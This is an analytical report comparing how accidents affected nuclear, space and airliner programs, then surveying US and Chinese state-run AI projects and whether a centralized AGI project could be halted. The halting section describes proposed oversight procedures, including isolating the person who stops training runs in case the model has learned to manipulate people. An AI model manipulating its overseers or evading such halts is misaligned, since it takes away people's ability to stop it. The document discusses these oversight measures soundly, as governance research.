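Monju was a breeder reactor on the Sea of Japan coast. Japan imports nearly all its fuel and wanted breeders for the same reason the United States had planned Clinch River. In December 1995, less than four months after Monju first supplied electricity, hundreds of kilograms of liquid sodium leaked from a pipe and caught fire. Nobody was hurt and no radioactivity escaped. But the state-owned operator edited a video to hide the damage, and the project suffered more when this came out than it had from the leak.

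Monju stayed shut for more than 14 years. It restarted in May 2010, but that August a three-tonne device for handling fuel fell into the reactor vessel, and the reactor never ran again. The operator admitted in 2012 that it had skipped inspections of about 10,000 components. In 2013 the tougher nuclear regulator that Japan had created in response to Fukushima banned preparations for a restart, and two years later it told the government to find a more competent operator. The government could not find one and decided in December 2016 to close the plant.

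Japan had spent about 1 trillion yen on Monju. The government estimated that another restart would cost at least 540 billion yen and dismantling 375 billion. Under the stopping rule, the dismantling cost would count in favor of a restart only if restarting avoided it. Japan would have had to dismantle Monju eventually anyway, so a restart made sense only if its benefits were worth nearly the full 540 billion.

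A breeder reactor can survive a sodium leak. Russia's BN-600 has run since 1980, although water leaked into its sodium 12 times in its first 24 years, and Russia started a larger breeder beside it in 2014. In Japan, the 1995 sodium leak at Monju gave the reactor's opponents time. While Monju stood idle, uranium remained affordable, the operator lost the public's trust, and Japan responded to the Fukushima accident by creating a regulator with the power to refuse a restart. President Carter's suspension of licensing similarly gave opponents of the Clinch River breeder time.

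When the Japanese government closed Monju, it planned to continue breeder research at Joyo, a smaller test reactor, and in cooperation with France.

### Germany changes its mind twice

German utilities owned the country's commercial reactors, but the federal government had paid for much of the early development and controlled the law governing the reactors. An anti-nuclear movement had existed since the early 1970s. After the 1986 Chernobyl explosion spread fallout across Europe, the Social Democrats adopted a policy of closing the reactors. They could not act on it until 1998, when they formed a government with the Greens.

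A 2002 German law banned new commercial reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity, based on a total operating life of about 32 years. The last reactors would have closed in the early 2020s. In the autumn of 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's center-right coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, which moved the final closures to the mid-2030s.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and three of them melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Within days Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut for three months. Later that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. On 30 June the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

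Merkel said Fukushima had changed her view of the risk because it happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. Her critics thought she was trying to save votes. The two motives are difficult to separate, since she acted before the state election but already knew it would be close.

Fukushima brought Germany's final reactor closure forward by more than ten years compared with Merkel's own law, which was only months old. Compared with the 2002 law, it barely changed the final date, though the oldest reactors closed sooner. The accident largely restored the schedule that German opponents of nuclear power had won in 2002 and lost under Merkel's law.

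The closures also took a long time. Germany shut its last three reactors on 15 April 2023, 12 years after the accident. It had kept them open a few months longer than planned because Russia had cut off its gas. In 2021 the government had agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation.

### Why France kept its reactors

France kept its nuclear industry after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. It got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power in 1986 and more than 75% in 2011, compared with less than a quarter in Germany. France had little coal or gas of its own, so replacing the reactors would have required large imports. A state-owned utility ran them, and both the main conservative party and most of the left supported them.

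After Fukushima, the French regulator ordered safety upgrades. François Hollande, who needed the Greens' support, promised in the 2012 election campaign to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half by 2025. Parliament wrote the target into law in 2015, but later governments postponed and then dropped it. Only one plant closed, Fessenheim in 2020. France now plans at least six new reactors, according to Mediafax's summary of a Financial Times report.

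French opponents of nuclear power won a closure when they entered government. In 1997, 11 years after Chernobyl, a newly elected Socialist government that included the Greens announced that it would close Superphénix, a large breeder reactor with a poor operating record. The French and German cases together suggest that a foreign accident matters most where opponents are already close to a decision point and the country has other ways to produce its electricity.

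### Apollo after the fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire broke out in a sealed spacecraft during a launch rehearsal, killing Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which almost anything burns. A Senate committee blamed "overconfidence and complacency" after years of using oxygen without an accident.

After the Apollo 1 fire, the press began to question whether to go to the Moon at all, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, an official history reproduced by Apollo Explorer. Both chambers of Congress investigated. But the fire had no immediate effect on NASA's 1967 budget or its 1968 request, because the agency saved money by suspending flights. NASA reported that the delay later raised the total cost.

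By April 1967 a NASA official was recommending a new contract with North American, the company that built the spacecraft. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* records that the company gave up its incentive fee for the burned spacecraft and agreed to make the changes resulting from the fire without charge, including a hatch that astronauts could open quickly. Engineers could therefore offer Congress a cause for the fire and a repair within months.

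Apollo also had a fixed goal. Kennedy had promised a Moon landing before 1970, the United States was racing the Soviet Union, and no other program could reach the Moon in time. Cancelling Apollo would have meant giving up the goal after NASA had already spent most of the money needed to reach it. The first crew landed 30 months after the Apollo 1 fire.

### Two Shuttle accidents, two results

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up during reentry on 1 February 2003. Both accidents happened in the same program and killed seven astronauts, so comparing them is a useful way to test what else affects whether an accident ends a program.

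In 1986 there was a reasonable case for giving up on the Shuttle, or at least for not buying more. NASA had justified the program by promising cheap launches that would make other rockets unnecessary. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Another Shuttle?* argued that this goal was out of reach and that NASA had not made a persuasive case for replacing Challenger.

On 15 August 1986 Reagan nevertheless ordered a new orbiter, the part of the Shuttle that carries the crew. He said in his announcement (Reagan Library, 1986) that without it NASA would have to postpone or cancel projects such as the space station. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Seeks Funds to Build Fourth Shuttle* (1986) put the price at about $2 billion, and Time's *Brighter Future for Nasa?* at $2.8 billion. Reagan later vetoed the authorization bill that approved the orbiter because of an unrelated clause creating a space council.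 Work could still start because Congress had already appropriated $272 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Vetoes NASA's Fourth Shuttle Budget* explained.

The Shuttle did lose part of its mission when Reagan took NASA out of the business of launching private satellites. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the agency had 44 contracts for such launches but expected to complete only about 15 before they expired. Private rockets could take over this work, but no other American rocket could carry astronauts, and Reagan kept the Shuttle for that purpose.

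After the second accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the Shuttle was "not inherently unsafe" but that the country should replace it "as soon as possible" for carrying people to orbit. It also recommended that NASA recertify the Shuttle, checking every part and system, before flying it beyond 2010. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, said the Shuttle might not pass or that the process might cost too much.

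On 14 January 2004 President George W. Bush set 2010 as the Space Shuttle's retirement date. In *Remarks at the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, Bush (2004) said the Shuttle would first help finish the space station, because the United States had obligations to 15 partner countries. A new spacecraft would carry its first crew by 2014. To pay for the plan, he wanted to reallocate $11 billion of NASA's existing five-year budget of $86 billion and add only about $1 billion.

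The safety record alone does not explain the different decisions after Challenger and Columbia. Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight, a failure rate of 4%. When Columbia was lost in 2003, the rate was just under 2%, or 2 of 113 flights, but NASA could no longer claim that it had repaired the one serious fault.

Between the two accidents, the Shuttle program's circumstances changed more than its safety record. The Shuttle was five years old in 1986 and almost 22 in 2003. The board argued that the end of the Cold War had removed the main political reason for sending Americans into space. In 1986 the planned space station had been a reason to build another orbiter. By 2004 the station was partly built, so officials could set its completion as the point when they would no longer need the Shuttle. Flying beyond that point would have meant paying for recertification, and under the retirement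 plan, NASA and its contractors could expect new work on a Moon program.

Before Columbia was lost, NASA had been considering flying the Shuttle until 2020 or later, so the accident probably brought its retirement forward by about a decade. But the investigation board found many reasons to replace the Shuttle that predated the accident, and it called the failure to develop a successor "a failure of national leadership".

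The Shuttle flew 22 more times and landed for the last time in July 2011, more than eight years after the accident. Its replacement was not ready, so Americans rode to the station on Russian capsules until 2020. Relying on Russia was awkward, but it allowed NASA to retire the Shuttle as planned without abandoning the station.

### What the accidents added

The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a government will end a program. Monju's leak injured nobody, and the R101 crash killed nearly seven times as many people as each Shuttle accident. Conditions that existed before the accident are a better guide. The airships had doubtful economics, Monju was an expensive reactor meant for a uranium shortage that had not arrived, and German voters had already elected one government that wanted to close the country's reactors.

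A program normally continues unless somebody acts to stop it, but once an accident has halted work, somebody has to approve a restart. This helps opponents who could not have won a vote to cancel. Apollo and, in 1986, the Shuttle restarted because the president still supported their goals and engineers could describe a repair. MacDonald and the Japanese regulator had less reason to approve a restart.

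The evidence for this comes from a handful of well-known accidents, and historians are more likely to write about an accident that ended a technology. France may be more typical, since most countries with nuclear power in 1986 still have it.

### How long does the effect last?

Laws passed and buildings demolished after an accident outlast public concern about it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected NASA's attention to safety to fade too, warning that the energy that follows an accident "will inevitably dissipate over time", as had happened after Challenger.

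In 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Swedes voted in a referendum to phase out nuclear power, and their parliament set 2010 as the end date. The government dropped the phase-out in 2009. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. By 2009 a new government was planning to build reactors again, but voters rejected the plan by a huge majority in a second referendum, held three months after Fukushima. Chernobyl's effect in Italy had lasted about 20 years before Fukushima renewed it.

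Japan, where the Fukushima accident happened, is now reopening its nuclear plants. It had 54 reactors in 2011 and has permanently closed 21. On 21 January 2026 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. It was the 15th of the remaining 33 reactors to restart, and TEPCO's first since the accident, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). The government's 2025 energy plan dropped an earlier promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power and aims to raise nuclear's share from less than 10% to 20% by fiscal 2040. The number of restarted reactors was still 15 in October, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

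The long closure made these restarts slow and expensive. TEPCO has spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen on safety at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and half the people working at the restarted reactor had never worked at an operating plant, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant*. Alarms interrupted the restart, and commercial operation began on 16 April, almost two months late. The plant also needs somewhere to put its used fuel, as Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that its cooling pools would be full in five years.

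A later shock can outweigh an earlier accident. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the war in Iran in 2026 raised fuel prices and made governments want energy that did not depend on imported oil and gas. In spring 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called Europe's retreat from nuclear power after Fukushima a "strategic mistake", Mediafax reported.

Belgium passed its phase-out law in 2003, when the Greens were in government, so energy prices explain its reversal better than fading memories of an accident do. Parliament repealed the policy in May 2025, but five of the seven reactors had closed by the following April, according to *Belgien stoppt Rückbau aller Atomkraftanlagen* (2026), an article in the right-wing German weekly Junge Freiheit. On 30 April 2026 the government stopped all dismantling and opened talks to buy all seven from the French company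 Engie.

The talks have gone badly. In October Prime Minister Bart De Wever had draft laws ready to force a sale, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that the two sides missed two deadlines and then agreed to a new target date of 12 December.

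How far a later government can reverse a closure may depend on the physical state of the reactor. The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors* reported that Tihange 1 was one of the strongest candidates for a restart, and that the government told workers there to stop weeks before they were due to remove key control equipment. Germany has let its utilities continue dismantling, so a future government that wanted nuclear power back would probably have to build new reactors.

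## Which state-run AI projects exist or are proposed, and who backs them?

A government directs a state-run AI project and pays for most of it, so the project depends on government money in a way that most advanced AI, such as Anthropic's Claude, does not. The closest American example is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. Some people have proposed much larger projects, and others want the government to own all or part of the AI companies.

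### What the Genesis Mission does

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He told the energy secretary to create a platform that combines government supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

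Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the Genesis Mission. In November 2026 the department counted 20 participating federal agencies. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* put the number at around 15 and said they had committed more than $5 billion.

Trump's order calls for AI models trained for particular scientific fields, and for AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. One project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours. Another will use AI to speed up calculations in particle physics. Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the mission does not appear to be building a frontier model, a general-purpose AI system that rivals the best available.

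Genesis-Science-1, which the department plans to develop with Arcee AI, is the closest thing to a general model. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1*, the developers will release the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Laboratories can then run it on their own computers without depending on a company's online service. It will train on tasks such as updating old scientific software and analyzing experiments. These aims are narrower than those of the leading AI companies.

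Genesis began partly as a new name for existing programs, as the Strategic Defense Initiative did. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by IFP, a think tank that supports the effort, found that the mission's original 26 research challenges came largely from existing projects at the department's 17 national laboratories. Most of the early money came from the department's regular budget. The Biden administration had proposed a similar effort, but it never got beyond planning.

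### Who benefits from Genesis

In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for research teams and received more than 5,000 submissions. It selected 278 projects in July. The figures below for those projects come from the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
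|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |

In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger Genesis Mission awards worth $159 million and a few smaller ones, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That brought the first-year total to 297 projects at 369 institutions.

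The department stressed in July that applications had come from all 50 states. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) reported that Gil later said the projects themselves were in all 50. Even if he is right, the money is spread thinly. The $293 million would average about $1 million per project, and the largest award announced in July was $60 million over three years. Many professors and laboratory managers have a reason to support Genesis, but few towns depend on it as Waxahachie depended on the Super Collider.

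The department also warned applicants that selection did not guarantee funding. Until it issues an award, it can end negotiations and withdraw the selection for any reason.

AI and computing companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help. FedScoop reports that about 70 organizations have joined the mission's consortium. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are among those that have signed agreements with the department. In return, members get access to the department's data, expertise and facilities. They also introduce thousands of scientists to their products, which could bring them paying customers.

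IFP wants the department to focus on fewer challenges so that it can show results more easily. But it warns that members of Congress may resist funding the mission if their own state or district gets nothing. The department has increased the number of challenges from 26 to 33, which may make the mission harder to manage but gives more laboratories and agencies a reason to defend it.

### Why the new office did not get its $1.2 billion

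The order that founded Genesis did not provide a budget. For fiscal year 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis and build supercomputers. House appropriators gave the office no money, and FedScoop reported on 23 November that both chambers had rejected the request, although a Senate committee's draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three existing offices.

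When it refused the $1.2 billion for AI research, the House committee may have objected mainly to the use of infrastructure money rather than to the research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the White House wanted to take the $1.2 billion from unspent money in the 2021 infrastructure law. The committee also refused to move $3.5 billion from the same source to power plants.

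According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the money would instead come from the department's Office of Science, the main federal funder of physics research. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the White House did propose cutting that office by $1.1 billion, or 13%. Researchers could reasonably conclude that Genesis would grow at their expense. Many scientists made the same complaint about the Super Collider. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

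Genesis also has critics among Democrats, who will control Congress from January. House Democrats challenged the energy secretary about it at a hearing in June, AIP reported. But IFP says using AI at the national laboratories has historically had bipartisan support, so Democrats may want to change the program more than end it.

The energy bill was among the spending bills Congress had not passed by the end of November. In October, Representative Chuck Fleischmann, who leads the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, said he expected it to pass by 11 December, when the current stopgap expires, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. Another stopgap would probably keep existing projects going without paying for the new office. Gil says the mission is already "limited by funding" and needs a decade of support from Congress.

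### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates government policy. It is not a project to build AI more capable than people, despite its name. Days earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* names three other leaders:

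- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

The "Super Intelligence Force" reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

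The force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force will also study how the government can use its existing powers to respond better to AI incidents. Clayton said in October that the force was considering requiring AI developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk (2026). He wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" without holding developers back.

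The task force can advise the president and urge agencies to use their existing powers. It cannot pass laws or fund itself, and nothing announced so far gives it laboratories or a model to build. It could still sponsor a larger project if it recommends one and Congress funds it.

Other parts of the government have started to organize around it. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, partly to serve as the main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's programs continued unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

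The Pentagon mostly uses AI that companies developed. According to a White House fact sheet from June 2026, Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology. This gives those agencies and their suppliers a reason to defend military AI spending, but it does not make the underlying models a state project.

### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

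In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a group that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that would match or exceed people at every mental task. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give their supplies the highest priority rating, so that factories would fill those orders first.

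Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described something similar that June in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start an AGI project, which he called "The Project". Researchers from the leading companies would work in secure facilities under government direction, and the companies would become something like defense contractors. He thought no startup could protect such powerful technology from Chinese spies or be trusted to control it alone.

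An AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need far more money than Genesis. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American economic output in its most expensive year. The same share today would be more than $120 billion a year, about 100 times the amount Congress has declined to give the new Energy Department office.

Critics of the commission pointed out that it offered little evidence of a comparable Chinese project. An American project might cause the race it was meant to win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would notice a project that large and might sabotage it, for example with cyberattacks. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought were unsure whether merging Western projects would slow the race or improve security. They opposed a merger mainly because it would give too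 much power to whoever controlled the single project.

The best argument for a state project is security, since a company may struggle to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. But the government could require better security, or help companies provide it, without running the research itself.

### Nationalization and public ownership

Nationalization would go further by making the government the owner of an AI company. The question became more practical in early 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act during its dispute with Anthropic. That law lets the president direct some private production for national defense. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, did not want nationalization, but he warned that March that technology companies would be nationalized if they eliminated office jobs while refusing to help the military.

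A president probably could not take over a company alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, which could mean hundreds of billions of dollars for one leading AI company. Employees could resign afterward, and the government would lose much of what it had paid for.

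Public shareholding is cheaper and less disruptive. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that large companies pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, which would go into a fund for all adult citizens. The US government has bought shares directly, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Intel's managers stayed in charge because the government agreed not to take a board seat.

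Supporters of government stakes in AI companies argue that the public should share the profits if AI replaces many workers. But regulators might hesitate to impose a rule that lowers the value of the government's shares. Citizens who received regular payments from a fund could become a much larger constituency than the scientists who benefit from Genesis.

### State-directed AI in China

China's government directs AI development more openly than the American government does, but it relies heavily on private companies. In 2017 it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In January 2025 it created an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and that August it published a plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services.

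The Chinese state backs research institutes such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but private companies have produced many of the country's best-known models. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund.

There is no solid public evidence that China has a single state project to build AGI. A secret one is possible, since the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons program for years. An AGI project would be harder to hide if it needed large data centers and many advanced chips, though a government could disguise their purpose.

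### Who would defend each project

| Project | Sponsor | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Energy Department and the White House | National laboratories, universities, AI and computing companies |
| Super Intelligence Force | Trump and the officials who lead it | Agencies that gain influence over AI policy |
| American AGI program | None yet in the executive branch | Leading AI companies, chipmakers, builders of data centers, power suppliers, the military |
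| Nationalized AI company | None | The agency that ran it, its contractors, staff who kept their jobs |
| Public shareholding | None yet for AI companies as a group | The Treasury, or citizens who received payments |
| Chinese AI programs | Communist Party leaders, ministries and local governments | State institutes, chipmakers, private AI companies |

An American AGI program would probably have the strongest political support of any project on this list from its first day. The companies that would receive its contracts already employ lobbyists, and states compete for their data centers. The B-1's supporters took years to build a similar network. But many of the AI companies could keep selling to private customers if the program ended, so they might fight less hard for it than a contractor with no other buyer.

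## Could a state-run AI project be halted once it had backers?

The United States has not started the AGI program that an advisory commission recommended to Congress in 2024, so nobody has had to try to stop it. But researchers have worked out rules that would let people halt such a project, and there is some historical evidence for testing the claim that its backers would prevent a halt.

### Why a single project might be easy to stop

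If the government ran a single AGI project, opponents would have one budget to cut, officials would have one chain of command to give orders through, and both groups would know where the project was. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that if the United States pooled its AI chips and spent 0.8% of GDP a year, NASA's share at the height of Apollo, it could train a model by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. The project would need roughly 27 million chips and 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho assumed a single site because that is the hardest case for the power supply. A project with several sites would be less conspicuous, but its managers could still switch it off.

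Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed rules for halting a government project from the inside. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and took no position on whether the government should start one. In an emergency, her procedure would work like this:

1. Any technical employee who suspects an extreme and imminent danger asks a designated colleague to stop the training run. That colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
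2. Within about an hour, the employee explains the decision to the teams that monitor risk and check compliance.
3. If they find the threat credible, the matter goes to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether training can resume.

The president could also order an immediate halt. The project would disconnect its data centers from outside networks for security, so he would have to act through the designated colleague rather than use a remote switch.

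Anyone on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. Letting any employee halt an AGI project would make sabotage easier, though. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a weaker version in which staff request a pause and another team quickly reviews the request.

The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints, such as before training begins and before employees start using a new model. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Without one, the project would stop, whereas most government programs continue by default. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects pauses to be necessary.

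She also thinks a single project could keep to its limits more easily than competing companies can. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. This argument is only partly convincing, because a state project would end competition between American companies but not with China.

A board with a veto over a national security project would also be new. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of the models for the proposal, can make recommendations about nuclear weapons plants, but the Energy Department can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make binding decisions, but it oversees commercial power plants. Congress would have to give the AGI board its powers by law, and a later Congress could take them away.

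### Why its backers might win

Clinch River and the Super Collider would have been of no use to anyone until they were finished, so nobody lost a service when Congress ended them. An AI project would produce useful models along the way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how attached people become to such models. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. These people build AI for a living, so they are probably more attached than most, but soldiers and intelligence analysts could also come to depend on a state project's models and defend the project as the Marines defended the V-22.

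The backers of a state-run AI project might resist a halt less if the government stopped training new models but let agencies keep using the existing ones. Opponents of a half-built particle accelerator could not offer its supporters a similar compromise, because an unfinished accelerator can't be used.

Secrecy would shield the project from most outside criticism, but it could also make the project easier to end quickly, as it did for the Manned Orbiting Laboratory. Copying is a harder problem, because a trained model is a set of files, and another agency, a contractor or a foreign spy with a copy could continue from where the project stopped. The N1's opponents were able to have the rockets cut up, but they could not have destroyed a file with copies in several places.

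The argument that backers would probably use most is that a rival state would continue. Two older programs help test it.

### The supersonic airliner and the Manhattan Project

President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner in June 1963, the day after Pan Am announced that it had taken options on Concorde, the British-French design. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew in December 1968 and Concorde in March 1969. Boeing was still working on its prototypes in March 1971, when the House voted 217 to 203 to stop paying for them and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. Supporters had warned that the country would lose jobs and its lead in aviation. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic boom and possible damage to the atmosphere.

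In May the House changed its mind and voted 201 to 197 to revive the airliner. Boeing's chairman said restarting would cost at least $500 million more, and the Senate refused by 58 to 37.

The United States lost little by cancelling its supersonic airliner. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months. Concorde flew until 2003, but only two airlines bought it. Britain had wanted to leave the Concorde project in 1964 and stayed partly because its treaty with France had no exit clause, so the fact that a rival kept going was not good evidence that the aircraft was worth building.

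The case shows that Congress can stop a program while rivals continue theirs, but those rivals were competing for airline sales. Members of Congress might vote differently if they believed the winner of a race could disable their country's defenses.

Work on the Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that they had no rival. American and British leaders had feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but in November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory soon afterward because he believed the project's purpose was gone. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit for that reason.

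By then the project had another use, because Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. The plants that made the bomb's fuel were finished or nearly so, and the government had spent most of the eventual $2 billion without telling the public. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the office of war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that the project would face relentless investigation if it failed. He suggested a review by outside scientists, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson dismissed the idea. Germany surrendered in May, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

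Scientists inside the project had no authority to decide how the bomb was used. Four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which made recommendations about its use, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that they were not full members and that their advice was not binding. Other scientists argued in the Franck Report for demonstrating the bomb before using it. Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned the president in July, but the petition did not reach him before the bombing.

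The two cases suggest that a program can be cancelled even when it has a rival and can continue without one. An American AGI project would probably not stop just because China's project turned out to be weak. But the Manhattan Project is an extreme case, because the United States was still at war and the bomb was nine months from completion when the Strasbourg papers were found.

### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

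Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful in one respect, because both give single individuals enormous responsibility. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few companies decide when to release powerful models.

But while a nuclear weapon does harm when a leader launches it, an AI model may do harm after its release, when people misuse it on a large scale. A president who stopped a state AI project could therefore prevent new releases but not control models people were already using.

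AI also has far more uses than a bomb. Armies depend on electricity and computers, yet governments have not needed to take over those whole industries to protect military secrets. If AI is more like electricity, a state project might end while the private AI industry kept growing.

These criticisms limit what the Manhattan Project can show about AI, but they apply less to what it shows about organizations. Officials who have spent billions in secret have the same reasons to find a new purpose for a project, whatever technology it uses.

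### How fast would a decision have to be?

Clinch River was stopped about 13 years after its authorization in 1970. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months.

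At that rate, tasks become eight times longer in one budget year. They would have become 16 times longer in the 16 months between the House's first vote to end the Super Collider and the project's termination.

METR updated the chart on 20 November 2026, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reported that some of these abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

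The pace of AI improvement is more certain than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that tests with clear right answers exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He cites internal OpenAI and Google data showing that agents reliably handle only much shorter tasks than those tests suggest. At OpenAI, the length of those tasks also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. He has the better evidence on practical usefulness. Yet OpenAI also found that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose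 from 23% in March to 46% in October, a large change in less than one budget year.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helped. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Some AI safety researchers now fear a catastrophe within months, although Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most people in that community thought extreme risks were more likely a few years away.

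A yearly appropriation would be too slow for a danger that developed in weeks, but there are faster ways to stop a program.

| Who could act | How | Time needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
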